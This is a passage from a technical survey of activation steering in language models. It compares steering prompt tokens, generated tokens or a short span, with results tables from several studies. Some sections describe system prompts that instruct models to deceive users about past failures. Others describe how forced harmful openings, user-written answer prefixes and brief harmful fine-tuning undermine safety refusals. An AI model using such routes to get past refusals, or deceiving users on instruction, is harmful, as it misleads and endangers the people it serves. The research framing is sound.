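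Leaving the prompt unsteered is a drawback if the prompt causes the behaviour the operator wants to correct. For example, when a system prompt tells the model to lie, the activations on that prompt stay unchanged, and every generated token attends to them.

### Steering everything against steering the response

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) gave models a malicious system prompt and tried to restore good behaviour by steering either all tokens, including the prompt, or only the generated tokens.

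The experiments covered two traits, honesty and compassion, in Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B. In the 112 honesty test scenarios, the system prompt gives the model a role and a specific earlier failure, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and instructs it to deflect when the affected user asks about it. In the 40 compassion test scenarios, users bring emotional problems to a model instructed to be dismissive.

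For each trait, Herbster and colleagues collected good and bad answers, averaged the activations over each answer's tokens, and trained a classifier to separate the two groups. The classifier supplies both a direction and a boundary between good and bad activations. They then compared three steering rules:

- The uniform rule adds the vector to every token in the mask with a constant coefficient. A coefficient of 1 equals the distance between the averages of the two groups.
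- The target rule edits only tokens on the bad side of the boundary. It moves each of them to one fixed point, which lies $\alpha$ standard deviations beyond the average of the good answers.
- The mirror rule also edits only tokens on the bad side, but in proportion to how far they are from the boundary. With a coefficient of 1, a token 3 units on the wrong side lands 3 units on the right side. With a coefficient of 4, it lands 21 units on the right side.

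Another language model, GPT-oss-120B, scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, meaning fluency, structure and grammar. Herbster and colleagues chose the layer and coefficient that gave the highest trait score while keeping at least 90% of the coherence of a model with a benign system prompt. Under the malicious prompt without steering, Llama scored 24 for honesty and 25 for compassion, and Qwen scored 31 and 20. Under the benign prompt, Llama scored 93 and 81, and Qwen scored 94 and 83.

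| Model and trait | Rule | Trait, all tokens | Trait, response only | Coherence, all tokens | Coherence, response only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, honesty | uniform | 75 | 38 | 89 | 91 |
| Llama, honesty | target | 77 | 42 | 87 | 89 |
| Llama, honesty | mirror | 62 | 42 | 89 | 91 |
| Llama, compassion | uniform | 78 | 62 | 87 | 93 |
| Llama, compassion | target | 75 | 62 | 91 | 94 |
| Llama, compassion | mirror | 71 | 62 | 95 | 94 |
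| Qwen, honesty | uniform | 80 | 45 | 93 | 91 |
| Qwen, honesty | target | 66 | 47 | 92 | 92 |
| Qwen, honesty | mirror | 54 | 39 | 93 | 93 |
| Qwen, compassion | uniform | 71 | 60 | 95 | 93 |
| Qwen, compassion | target | 77 | 58 | 95 | 94 |
| Qwen, compassion | mirror | 78 | 58 | 95 | 95 |

Steering all tokens gave a higher trait score than steering only the response in all twelve comparisons, by 15 to 37 points for honesty and 9 to 20 for compassion. With the uniform rule on Llama, steering all tokens recovered 74% of the honesty that the malicious prompt had removed, compared with 20% for steering only the response. For compassion, the figures were 95% and 66%.

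Response-only steering gained little coherence in exchange. On Llama, its answers were more coherent in five of the six comparisons, by 2 to 6 points. On Qwen, they were never more coherent, and in three comparisons they were 1 or 2 points worse.

Herbster and colleagues suggest that steering the prompt weakens the malicious instruction before the model starts to write. If so, the size of the gap depends on the test, which always puts the harmful influence in the prompt. Heyman and Vandeputte pushed models towards a trait and found almost no difference between steering both the question and the answer and steering only the answer. The two results are compatible if steering the prompt matters mainly when the prompt opposes the vector.

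The coefficient search may also have put response-only steering at a disadvantage. In nine of the twelve comparisons, both modes use the same layer and coefficient, although a coefficient that suits one set of tokens need not suit another. In five of the six honesty comparisons, the response-only coefficient is the largest that Herbster and colleagues tried, and coherence was still above their floor of about 86. A larger coefficient might have closed part of the gap, though the gap is large, at 35 points.

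The experiment does not test the main claimed benefit of steering only generated tokens, that a model keeps more of its abilities when the question is left unsteered. Herbster and colleagues tested general ability and long conversations with all tokens steered. In that mode, steering Llama for honesty with the uniform rule lowered its MMLU score by about 13 points. They give no matching figure for steering the response alone.

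### Steering the verb, or the token before it

Steering only generated tokens can also mean steering just a few of them. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) steered the tense and aspect of verbs. Aspect is the difference between "she drives" and "she is driving". Tense and aspect are well suited to studying which tokens to steer because they are expressed at a definite place in the sentence.

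In their main experiments, they steered the last position at every generation step, as inference-time intervention does, and searched over layers and coefficients. When the prompt asked for a random sentence, steering produced an intact sentence in the intended tense 94% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B and 96% on Qwen-2.5-7B. When the prompt contained examples that pulled towards another tense, the best result was 73%. These experiments do not compare steering at different positions.

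Klerings and colleagues compared positions in a smaller case study with two tasks. In the first, the prompt shows sentences followed by exact copies, and the model must copy the next sentence. In the second, the model must rewrite a sentence in another tense. The table shows what Llama-3.1-8B wrote when they steered it towards the past tense at eight positions.

| Tokens steered | Copying "It is snowing." | Putting "It was snowing." into the present |
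|---|---|---|
| None | It is snowing. | It is snowing. |
| All verb tokens in the prompt | It was snowing. | It is snowing. |
| Last verb token in the prompt | It is snowing. | It is snowing. |
| End of the sentence in the prompt | It is snowing. | It is snowing. |
| Final prompt token | It is snowing. | It is snowing. |
| Last token at every generation step | It was a day… | It was a year… |
| Generated token before the verb | It was snowing. | It was snowing. |
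| First generated verb token | It is snowing. | It is snowing. |
| All generated verb tokens | It is snowing. | It is snowing. |

The pattern among the generated tokens arises because the model predicts each word at the token before it. Steering at "It" can turn "is" into "was", but by the time the code steers "is", the model has already chosen the tense. Steering at every step also produced "was", but the continued steering then made the sentence lose its subject matter.

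Klerings and colleagues conclude that steering during generation is more effective than steering the prompt. Prompt steering worked only in the copying task, and only when they steered every token of the verb. The evidence is thin. The table covers two sentences, one per column, both about snow and both steered towards the same tense on the same model. The wider case study covers two tenses and three examples per task, which the researchers judged by reading the outputs. They kept it small because they had to label the parts of speech token by token. It shows that the same vector can succeed, do nothing or ruin the sentence depending on the token, but not how often each outcome occurs.

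It also doesn't favour steering the whole answer, which failed on both sentences. The position that worked both times was one generated token, which the researchers chose because they knew from the unsteered answer where the verb would fall. Anyone steering an open-ended answer would have to generate it once without steering to find that token, and the steered answer might then put its verb somewhere else.

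## The case for steering only the prompt

Prompt-only steering adds the vector while the model processes the prompt, but not while it generates the answer. The edit still affects the whole answer through the KV cache. When Klerings and colleagues steered at every step, the vector kept acting on a sentence after it had already had its intended effect, and prompt-only steering avoids this.

Researchers have used prompt-only steering since 2023, at first with vectors that needed no training. The most detailed evidence comes from a 2026 method that trains a vector to steer just a few prompt tokens.

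### Activation addition

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, introduced activation addition, which needs only one pair of contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". It has four steps:

1. Pad the shorter prompt with spaces on the right until both prompts have the same number of tokens, $k$.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record the residual stream of every token at layer $\ell$.
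3. Subtract the two recordings token by token, so that the first token of "Hate" comes off the first token of "Love", and so on.
4. Run the user's prompt up to layer $\ell$, add the differences to its tokens from position $a$ onwards, and let the model continue.

In symbols, with $c$ as the coefficient:

$$d_j = h_j^{+} - h_j^{-}, \qquad h_{a+j-1} \leftarrow h_{a+j-1} + c\, d_j \qquad (j = 1, \ldots, k)$$

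The result is a short series of vectors, one for each steered token, whereas later methods add the same vector to every token they steer. The number of steered tokens depends on the length of the contrasting prompts, so a two-word pair steers a few tokens however long the user's prompt is.

Turner and colleagues steered GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019, with "Anger" minus "Calm" at layer 20 and a coefficient of 10. The model splits each of these words into two tokens, and both steering prompts begin with the same BOS token, where the difference is zero. When the user's prompt was "I think you're", they therefore added the difference between "Ang" and "Cal" to "I", and the difference between the two endings to "think". The unsteered model went on to discuss advertising budgets, while the steered model produced a stream of insults. For examples like this one, they generated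 three completions and printed the most compelling, so the examples show that the method can work but not how often.

In larger tests, adding a vector for weddings at the best layer made more than 90% of GPT-2-XL's completions mention weddings, compared with about 2% without it. A "Love" minus "Hate" vector was used to make Llama-3-8B continue negative film reviews in a positive tone. It raised the success rate from 41.7% to 66.9% but made the text less fluent. Perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is according to another language model, rose from 6.1 to 15.2. The same vector reduced the toxicity of Llama-3's text only slightly, from 0.114 to 0.108 on a scale from 0 to 1.

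Turner and colleagues tested whether adding a vector at the start of a prompt has the same effect as inserting an extra word there. They compared the wedding vector with the word "weddings" placed before each sentence, and the vector seems to be more selective. On sentences about weddings, the vector lowered GPT-2-XL's perplexity by 12.5% and the word lowered it by 11%. On unrelated sentences, the vector changed perplexity by less than 1%, while the word raised it by 13%.

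### Front, middle or end of the prompt

Turner and colleagues add the differences at the front of the prompt in all their experiments. They report that starting further into the prompt steers more strongly, but that editing the last token reliably breaks the syntax of the output. They suggest this happens because the model has no chance to integrate the addition through its usual attention. They give no scores for the different positions, so it isn't clear how much more strongly the later ones steer.

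The size of the edits may also explain the broken syntax. At a coefficient of 10, the anger vector is nearly ten times as long as the activations it modifies, and Turner and colleagues estimate that it makes up about 90% of the next layer's input at the steered tokens. When those tokens are at the front of the prompt, the model can still get the user's meaning from the others. But the last token predicts the first word of the answer, and an edit of that size may overwrite the information needed to choose a grammatical word. If so, a smaller vector could work there.

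Another problem with the token-by-token subtraction is that the matching has no clear meaning. It is hard to say why the difference between the endings of "Anger" and "Calm" should be added to the word "think". Some pairs also work well even though their words don't line up, such as "Wedding Planning Adventures" and "Adventures in self-discovery".

Mismatched prompt pairs may work because the model processes both prompts through several layers before the subtraction. By then, attention has moved information between tokens, so one position may hold a summary of the whole phrase while the others matter little. If so, there is less reason to keep a series of vectors in order, because a researcher could add the vector from that position wherever it works best.

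### One vector at the final token

Mean-centring doesn't use matched examples. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, average the activations over a set of texts with the desired property, such as fantasy stories. They then subtract the average over a sample of general training text, which removes an offset that all of a model's activations share. The method doesn't need an opposite, so it can be used for properties that have no obvious one, such as being a fantasy story.

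Jorgensen and colleagues always add the resulting vector at the final token, in one layer. In an example on Llama-2-7B, this changed a story about a boy who had been playing football into one about a magical fairy in the garden. The text remained grammatical, so steering the final token doesn't always break syntax, though it did for Turner and colleagues. The two papers don't directly contradict each other, because they use different models, vectors and coefficients.

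The words "final token" leave open whether the edit happens once, at the end of the prompt, or again at the newest token of every forward pass. This makes little difference in one of the paper's tests, where GPT-J-6B has to answer with a country's capital or a word's French translation. The last prompt token predicts the start of the answer, so it is a natural place to steer. Mean-centring raised accuracy across six such tasks from 29.2% to 45.7%, but that result is about how to compute the vector. The number of edits makes a large difference for the stories, where the models wrote 80 tokens and the edit could happen once or 80 times.

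### Training a vector for a few prompt tokens

Bao and colleagues designed the Prompt-Only Steering Vector, or PrOSV, for prompt tokens from the start. It adds one vector $v$, multiplied by a coefficient $c$, at the first $p$ tokens and the last $s$ tokens of an $m$-token prompt:

$$\{1, \ldots, p\} \;\cup\; \{m-s+1, \ldots, m\}$$

The code adds the vector only during prefill. When set to steer the first two and last two tokens, it steers positions 1, 2, 19 and 20 of a 20-token prompt. On Google's Gemma models, these are the BOS token, the marker that opens the user's turn, the word "model" that introduces the answer, and the newline after it. All four belong to the chat template, so the method never adds the vector to the user's words. Because it steers the last prompt token, it can change the first word of the answer.

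The vector is trained on the AxBench examples. The simpler of two training objectives raises the probability of answers that contain the concept. These answers average about 100 tokens, but the vector is applied to only a few tokens before them, so training favours a vector whose effect lasts throughout the answer.

Training the coefficient along with the vector avoids a later search but is easy to get wrong. Suppose a training step changes the coefficient by $\Delta c$ and the vector by $\Delta v$. The edit then changes by

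$$\Delta(cv) = (\Delta c)\,v + c\,(\Delta v) + (\Delta c)(\Delta v)$$

Bao and colleagues ask how these three terms behave as a model's width $n$, the length of its residual stream vectors, becomes very large. If a term shrinks towards zero, the coefficient or the vector has effectively stopped learning. If a term grows without limit, training becomes unstable. Their optimiser, Adam, rescales the gradients so that the size of each step depends mainly on the learning rate. The third term therefore keeps a constant size only if the two learning rates satisfy

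$$\eta_c \, \eta_v = \Theta(1)$$

Their product must therefore not depend on the width. If the vector learns more slowly in a wider model, the coefficient must learn proportionally faster. The other two terms require that the starting values of $c$ and $v$ grow no faster with width than their learning rates do.

They start the entries of $v$ at about $1/\sqrt{n}$ and the coefficient at $\beta\sqrt{n}$, where $\beta$ is a number they tune. For a model of width $n = 2{,}500$ and $\beta = 4$, the coefficient would start at 200. The theory gives only the scaling, so they still searched for the exact settings, to which the results were very sensitive. The best concept scores came when $\beta$ was above 1 and the coefficient had a higher learning rate than the vector.

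### Which prompt tokens to steer

To choose which tokens to steer, Bao and colleagues trained vectors for ten AxBench concepts on each of three models (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-32B), repeating each run with three random seeds. The prompts were short, averaging 13 to 21 tokens depending on the model. The table shows the overall AxBench score, then the concept score alone, both out of 2.

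| Tokens steered | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sequence | 0.65 / 0.97 | 0.86 / 1.17 | 0.93 / 1.27 |
| Whole prompt | 0.54 / 1.12 | 0.71 / 1.41 | 0.88 / 1.58 |
| First four | 0.59 / 0.63 | 0.73 / 0.85 | 0.94 / 0.97 |
| Last four | 0.69 / 0.83 | 0.77 / 1.03 | 1.08 / 1.24 |
| First and last | 0.67 / 0.79 | 0.91 / 1.12 | 1.10 / 1.24 |
| First two and last two | 0.70 / 0.82 | 0.92 / 1.14 | 1.16 / 1.33 |
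| First four and last four | 0.69 / 0.85 | 0.89 / 1.09 | 1.13 / 1.30 |

Steering the whole prompt gave the highest concept scores on all three models, higher even than steering the full sequence, so a model can work a concept into its answer when only the prompt is steered. But whole-prompt steering also had the lowest overall score on every model, tying on one with steering the last two tokens, because adding the concept made the answers worse at doing what the user had asked.

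Steering the first two and last two tokens gave the best overall scores, and steering only the first and last came close. Which tokens are steered seems to matter more than how many. On the Gemma models, the chat template puts four tokens before the user's text and five after it, so the first four and last four are all template tokens. Steering these eight scored 0.69 and 0.89, while steering the whole prompt, including the user's words, scored 0.54 and 0.71. This suggests that the loss of quality comes largely from steering the question, which fits the argument that an accurate record of the request helps the model answer it.

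Bao and colleagues suggest that steering the opening tokens has different effects from steering the closing tokens. The opening tokens hold mostly formatting information and, apart from the BOS token, receive little attention, so steering them does little harm but also brings in little of the concept. The closing tokens come immediately before the answer and affect it strongly, so steering them helps with the concept but can hurt quality. Steering both would then give a compromise between concept and quality. The test did not examine this hypothesis directly.

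Each cell also gives the highest overall score and the highest concept score from a grid of training settings, chosen separately, so the two numbers may come from different vectors. With only ten concepts, a difference of 0.02 between two rows means little, but the gap between whole-prompt steering and the best placement is 0.16 to 0.28.

Steering the opening tokens also changes the cached entries for the rest of the prompt, so a serving system could not reuse an unsteered cache of a long system prompt. The scores don't reflect this drawback, which steering only the closing tokens avoids.

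### Results on AxBench

Bao and colleagues then used two opening and two closing tokens on the full benchmark, with 500 concepts for each Gemma model and 100 for Qwen2.5-32B. They trained the coefficient and the vector together for both full-sequence and prompt-only steering, using both the simpler objective and a RePS-type preference objective.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
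|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 |
| Full sequence, simpler objective | 0.736 | 0.821 | 0.919 |
| Prompt only, simpler objective | 0.758 | 0.859 | 1.049 |
| Full sequence, preference objective | 0.769 | 0.886 | 0.982 |
| Prompt only, preference objective | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 |

Prompt-only steering scored higher than full-sequence steering in all six comparisons. On the Gemma models, its lead was only 0.02 to 0.04. Scores have a standard deviation of about 0.37 across concepts, so an average over 500 concepts has a standard error of nearly 0.02. The lead on Qwen, about 0.12 to 0.13, is more convincing, although that average covers fewer concepts. Prompt-only steering also beat an ordinary written prompt on Gemma-2-2B and, with the preference objective, on Qwen, but not on Gemma-2-9B.

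Prompt-only vectors led because their outputs answered the question better. In three of the six comparisons, they had slightly lower concept scores than full-sequence vectors, but their higher relevance scores made up for this. Fluency hardly differed.

Prompt-only steering failed completely for some concepts. Bao and colleagues list the ten lowest-scoring concepts on Gemma-2-2B under the simpler objective. Seven scored exactly 0 overall, usually because the concept never appeared in the answers. Eight of the ten concern code, such as HTML markup elements, and the other two concern mathematics, although code and mathematics together make up only about a third of the benchmark's concepts for that model. The list covers only prompt-only vectors, so full-sequence vectors may struggle with the same concepts.

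### Arithmetic and long prompts

Bao and colleagues measured how much general ability a steered model keeps with short versions of two standard tests, tinyMMLU (multiple-choice questions from many subjects) and tinyGSM8K (school-level arithmetic word problems). They put five worked examples before each question, so the average tinyGSM8K prompt was about 1,000 tokens long. They steered the model towards an unrelated concept while it answered, and averaged the results over 50 concepts.

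They also scored the tinyGSM8K answers for steering, as in AxBench, so the table shows both how often the model got the arithmetic right and how strongly the steering worked on the same prompts. All the vectors in the table come from the simpler objective.

| Model | Method | tinyMMLU, % correct | tinyGSM8K, % correct | Concept score on tinyGSM8K | Overall score on tinyGSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
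| Gemma-2-2B | none | 54.0 | 79.0 | | |
| Gemma-2-2B | prompting | 53.7 | 61.0 | 1.12 | 1.03 |
| Gemma-2-2B | full sequence | 41.5 | 10.7 | 1.18 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-2-2B | prompt only | 52.9 | 50.5 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Gemma-2-9B | none | 74.0 | 93.0 | | |
| Gemma-2-9B | prompting | 62.1 | 88.6 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Gemma-2-9B | full sequence | 54.2 | 8.6 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-2-9B | prompt only | 55.4 | 68.4 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
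| Qwen2.5-32B | none | 74.0 | 97.0 | | |
| Qwen2.5-32B | prompting | 63.8 | 93.4 | 1.55 | 1.47 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | full sequence | 41.1 | 6.6 | 1.02 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | prompt only | 58.4 | 78.2 | 1.02 | 1.04 |

Full-sequence steering sharply reduced the models' arithmetic accuracy. On Qwen2.5-32B, it fell from 97.0% to 6.6%, compared with 78.2% under prompt-only steering. The difference was smaller on multiple-choice questions, and on Gemma-2-9B it was only about one percentage point. Arithmetic may suffer more because solving a problem takes many dependent steps, and a vector that acts on every step has many chances to cause an error.

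The comparison on the two Gemma models makes prompt-only steering look better than it should, because its vectors barely worked on these long prompts. On Gemma-2-2B, the concept score was 0.33, against 1.18 for the full-sequence vector, so the weak steering probably explains some of the preserved accuracy. Only the Qwen comparison is close to fair in steering strength, because the two kinds of vector produced almost the same concept score. Prompt-only steering still kept far more arithmetic ability on Qwen, and its answers were much more relevant, at 1.91 out of 2 compared with 1.19.

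With the preference objective, accuracy on Qwen was 79.2% for prompt-only steering and 6.9% for full-sequence steering, though the full-sequence vector now had the higher concept score (1.28 against 1.02). Full-sequence vectors reduce accuracy less at lower coefficients, so the size of the accuracy gap also depends on how strongly each method steers.

Bao and colleagues think steering worked poorly on the Gemma models because four steered tokens had to influence the answer to a very long prompt, and that it worked well on Qwen because that model is larger and more capable. The worked examples may also have made steering harder, since they show the model five answers that don't mention the concept. With only one large model and two small ones from a different family, it is hard to know whether size, model family or the particular vectors made the difference.

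Steering towards a programming concept sometimes made a model answer with correct Python code instead of a number, which the researchers counted as wrong. Asking for the concept in an ordinary written prompt also lowered accuracy, from 79.0% to 61.0% on Gemma-2-2B, so some of the loss comes from giving the model two tasks at once. Prompting still kept more accuracy than either kind of steering and had the highest overall scores on the long prompts.

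### Prompts that forbid the concept

Bao and colleagues also tested whether a user can cancel the steering by asking the model to avoid the concept. They had GPT-4o-mini add this request to the benchmark's instructions. For example, it changed a request for places to visit in November to exclude any mention of night-time. The table gives the overall scores, averaged over 50 concepts.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
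|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.102 | 0.080 | 0.125 |
| Full sequence, simpler objective | 0.590 | 0.791 | 0.914 |
| Prompt only, simpler objective | 0.427 | 0.582 | 0.707 |
| Full sequence, preference objective | 0.737 | 0.847 | 0.925 |
| Prompt only, preference objective | 0.457 | 0.601 | 0.775 |

Full-sequence vectors resisted best on every model. Prompt-only vectors did worse, and a written steering prompt placed before the user's instruction failed almost completely. On Qwen with the simpler objective, the full-sequence score was nearly the same as on ordinary instructions (0.919 on ordinary instructions, 0.914 here), while the prompt-only score fell by about a third, from 1.049 to 0.707. The two tests use different numbers of concepts, so the size of the fall is approximate.

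This weakness follows from the method's main strength. Because the vector leaves the user's words unedited, the model keeps an accurate record of the question, but also of any instruction to avoid the concept. Every token of the answer can attend to that instruction, and no vector is added to the answer to counteract it. Herbster and colleagues suggested that steering the whole prompt weakens such an instruction before the model starts to write. If so, steering only four template tokens loses most of that benefit.

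Whether this matters depends on who controls the prompt. An operator who wants a particular writing style and has cooperative users loses little by steering only the prompt. But an operator who uses steering to prevent something users will try to get has a reason to prefer full-sequence vectors, even though they make the model worse at arithmetic.

### Why full-sequence vectors don't transfer

Bao and colleagues argue that adding a full-sequence vector at only four prompt tokens doesn't work, because full-sequence and prompt-only vectors act in different ways and point in different directions.

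The prompt-only and full-sequence vectors had different effects on attention in Gemma-2-2B, measured in the layer just after the edit. The question was "How can I make a cake?" and the steered concept was references to dates and publication information. With the prompt-only vector, attention looked much like that of the unsteered model. The main change was that the closing prompt tokens attended more to the user's question and less to the BOS token. With the full-sequence vector, tokens throughout the text attended heavily to the BOS token and less to one another. In three of the layer's eight attention heads, the model almost stopped attending to the content of the question.

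Full-sequence steering shifts every token's query, and the shifted queries may favour the BOS token, which would explain the pattern. A model that attends less to the numbers in a word problem would make more mistakes, so the attention maps suggest a plausible reason for the collapse in arithmetic. But the maps cover only one concept, one question and one layer of the smallest model, so they illustrate this explanation but don't prove it.

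For each benchmark concept, Bao and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the prompt-only vector and the full-sequence vector, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. It was always below 0.25, though never negative, and tended to be lower in larger models. Vectors that steered the same tokens but were trained with different objectives were much more alike, with similarities above 0.50. The choice of tokens therefore changed the vector's direction more than the choice of objective did.

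This affects how to read experiments that try one vector at several sets of tokens, such as those by Herbster and colleagues and by Klerings and colleagues. These experiments show where that particular vector works, but they may make a set of tokens look worse than it would with a better-suited vector. Klerings and colleagues found that prompt steering mostly failed in their case study, but they never looked for a vector suited to the prompt.

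The benefits of PrOSV likewise apply only to trained vectors. Training requires suitable answers for each concept, and quality depends on having enough of them. With only three training examples instead of 72, the overall score on Gemma-2-2B was 0.438, and it rose with more examples. Bao and colleagues did not study how to place untrained vectors, such as differences in means, at chosen prompt tokens, and they leave how to set coefficients for such vectors to future work.

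They did test one untrained method that acts only through the prompt, the cache steering of Belitsky and colleagues, on ten concepts with Qwen2.5-32B. It scored 0.180, compared with 0.919 for a trained full-sequence vector. However, the test used only one choice of strengths, and cache steering was designed for styles of reasoning, not for working a topic into an answer.

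## The case for stopping after the first few tokens

Short-span steering adds the vector at the last prompt token, where the model predicts the first token of its answer, and stops there or a few generated tokens later. This can work only if the start of an answer largely determines the rest. The best evidence that it does comes from research on how models learn to refuse.

### How an opening can decide an answer

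In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a model's answers. They gave 330 harmful instructions to the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, which have had no safety training, and GPT-4 judged whether the answers were harmful. They then forced each answer to begin with a stock refusal phrase and let the model continue. The table shows how often the answers were harmful.

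| Forced opening | Llama-2-7B, base | Gemma-7B, base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Text that begins with a refusal rarely goes on to comply, and the base models presumably learned this pattern from ordinary writing. Safety-trained models seem to rely on it too. On these instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. Qi and colleagues also compared the next-token probabilities of trained and base models at each position in harmful answers, and found a much larger gap at the first few tokens than later.

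They trace this to how safety training works. People don't write training examples in which the model starts helping with a crime and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful text that would be penalized, so it learns little about how to recover from a bad start.

The first few tokens can also push a safety-trained model toward harmful answers. When Qi and colleagues forced such models to begin with the opening tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50% as the forced opening grew longer. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps, and the model's predictions changed most for the first few tokens.

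For steering, this suggests that a vector only has to produce the right opening, and the model will continue from it without further steering. The last prompt token is the natural place for such an edit. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) gives another reason to choose it, at least for refusal. In its experiments, the assistant header, the template tokens that introduce the model's turn, was inserted partway through answers. Harmful content was much easier to detect in the activations at those header tokens than at the generated tokens. A chat model's last prompt token usually belongs to this header, but a signal that is easy to detect at a token isn't necessarily easy to change there.

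Steering only the first few tokens is less effective when a user can write the first words of the answer. The prediction at the last prompt token then no longer matters, and a vector added there can affect the answer only through the KV cache. A refusal vector that works mainly by producing "Sorry" would lose most of its effect.

How much the opening matters also depends on the model's training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared staged safety training with a standard method. Between positions 20 and 100 of unsafe answers, the average suppression of unsafe tokens was 9.0 with staged training and 3.3 with the standard method. The first few tokens should therefore matter less after staged training.

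### Prefix Steering

Zhu and Zhu built a method on this idea in October 2026 and called it Prefix Steering. It adds an existing steering vector with a constant coefficient at $k$ consecutive positions, starting with the last prompt token, and adds nothing after that. With $k = 1$, the code edits only the last prompt token, and with $k = 5$ it also edits the first four generated tokens.

Zhu and Zhu compare this with what they call full steering, which starts at the same token and continues to the end of the answer. Full steering adds no vector to the rest of the prompt, so it is closer to generated-token steering than to full-sequence steering.

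Zhu and Zhu start by comparing steering with prompting. A written instruction enters the model once, at the beginning, yet it can shape an entire answer. They therefore ask whether editing a token already in the prompt can have the same effect as adding a new one.

### How an edited token can replace an added one

In one attention head, the last prompt token has residual stream $h_t$, key $k_t$ and value $v_t$, and a later token has query $q$. Suppose we append an extra prompt token with residual stream $h_p$, key $k_p$ and value $v_p$. The two prompt tokens' unnormalised attention weights, $a_t$ and $a_p$, are the exponentials of their attention scores.

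The head's output is the sum of weight times value over all tokens, divided by the sum of the weights. Together, the two tokens contribute $a_t v_t + a_p v_p$ to the top of that fraction and $a_t + a_p$ to the bottom. A single edited token makes exactly the same contributions if its new weight and value are

$$a_t' = a_t + a_p, \qquad v_t' = \frac{a_t v_t + a_p v_p}{a_t + a_p}$$

For example, if $a_t = 1$ and $a_p = 3$, the edited token needs a weight of 4 and a value made up of one quarter $v_t$ and three quarters $v_p$. Zhu and Zhu construct a vector $r$ that, when added to $h_t$, achieves both:

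1. Move $h_t$ part of the way towards $h_p$, by the fraction $a_p/(a_t + a_p)$. In the example, this is three quarters of the way. The value is a linear function of the residual stream, so it moves by the same fraction and lands on the required average.
2. Work out how much the attention score has to rise. Multiplying the weight by 4 means raising the score by $\log 4$, or about 1.39. The move in step 1 has already changed the score, usually by the wrong amount.
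3. Correct the score with a direction $z$ that the value matrix $W_V$ maps to zero. Adding any multiple of $z$ leaves the value as it was but changes the key, so the right multiple gives the required score.

The full vector is

$$r = \frac{a_p}{a_t + a_p}\,(h_p - h_t) + \mu z, \qquad \text{with } \mu \text{ chosen so that } \frac{q^\top W_K r}{\sqrt{d_k}} = \log\frac{a_t + a_p}{a_t}$$

Every other token contributes the same as before, so the head's output is identical in the two cases. This requires only a direction $z$ that $W_V$ maps to zero but that still affects the attention score. The requirement is mild because $W_V$ usually maps a long vector to a much shorter one, which sends many directions to zero.

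### What the proof holds fixed

The proof assumes that the other tokens' residual streams and the attending token's query are the same in both cases. It also leaves out normalisation and positional encoding. In a running model, an edit at one layer changes the states in later layers, so the result doesn't establish that steering and prompting are equivalent across a whole model.

The vector $r$ is also built for a single query, but each token of an answer has its own. Zhu and Zhu show that the match remains exact when the query changes only at right angles to two directions, the difference between the two original keys and the shift $W_K r$. If keys have 128 entries, the query can therefore change in at least 126 dimensions without affecting the match. For other changes, the error grows at most in proportion to the query's distance from the set of queries for which the match is exact.

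Steering becomes a harder way to imitate a prompt as the prompt gets longer or more tokens are steered, because each extra token can add another direction that the query must not move along. A single vector also has to work for every head in an attention layer. Zhu and Zhu give an example with two heads in which each head has a suitable vector but no vector works for both.

They tested these predictions in OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, using its real attention computation. Over 100 examples, the error was very small at the query they fitted the vector to and grew as the query moved away from it. The error also tended to grow with the number of prompt tokens they tried to imitate and the number of tokens they steered. Adding the same vector at more places therefore doesn't make steering a better imitation of a prompt.

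In their behavioural experiments, Zhu and Zhu use ordinary differences in means instead of the constructed vector, which would have to change with every prompt. They compared the two directions for safety in OLMo 3 7B and found positive cosine similarity at every layer they checked. They call the directions "highly correlated" in the main text but claim only "partial directional alignment" in the appendix, and the weaker wording is safer. The theorem shows that a single edit can act like an added token, but only experiments can show whether a difference in means does so.

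### Trading positions for strength

Steering a short span changes fewer tokens, so it may need a larger coefficient. Zhu and Zhu derive a rule for how much larger by comparing two cases, one where the code adds $\lambda r$ at every token in a set $S$ and one where it adds $\beta r$ at just one token $j$ in $S$.

If the attention weights stayed at their original values, each steered token would shift the head's output by its share of attention times the change in its value. The whole set would produce a shift of $\lambda \times (\text{share of } S) \times W_V r$, and the single token would produce $\beta \times (\text{share of } j) \times W_V r$. Setting these equal gives

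$$\beta^* = \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i \in S} a_i}{a_j}$$

Suppose $\lambda = 0.1$, the steered tokens together receive half of all attention, and the chosen token receives 0.05. Then $\beta^* = 0.1 \times 0.5 / 0.05 = 1$, so the single edit has to be ten times as strong as each edit it replaces. If the chosen token received 0.4 instead, $\beta^*$ would be only 0.125. When all the steered tokens receive equal attention, $\beta^*/\lambda$ equals the number of steered tokens, so replacing 128 edits of strength 0.1 takes one edit of strength 12.8.

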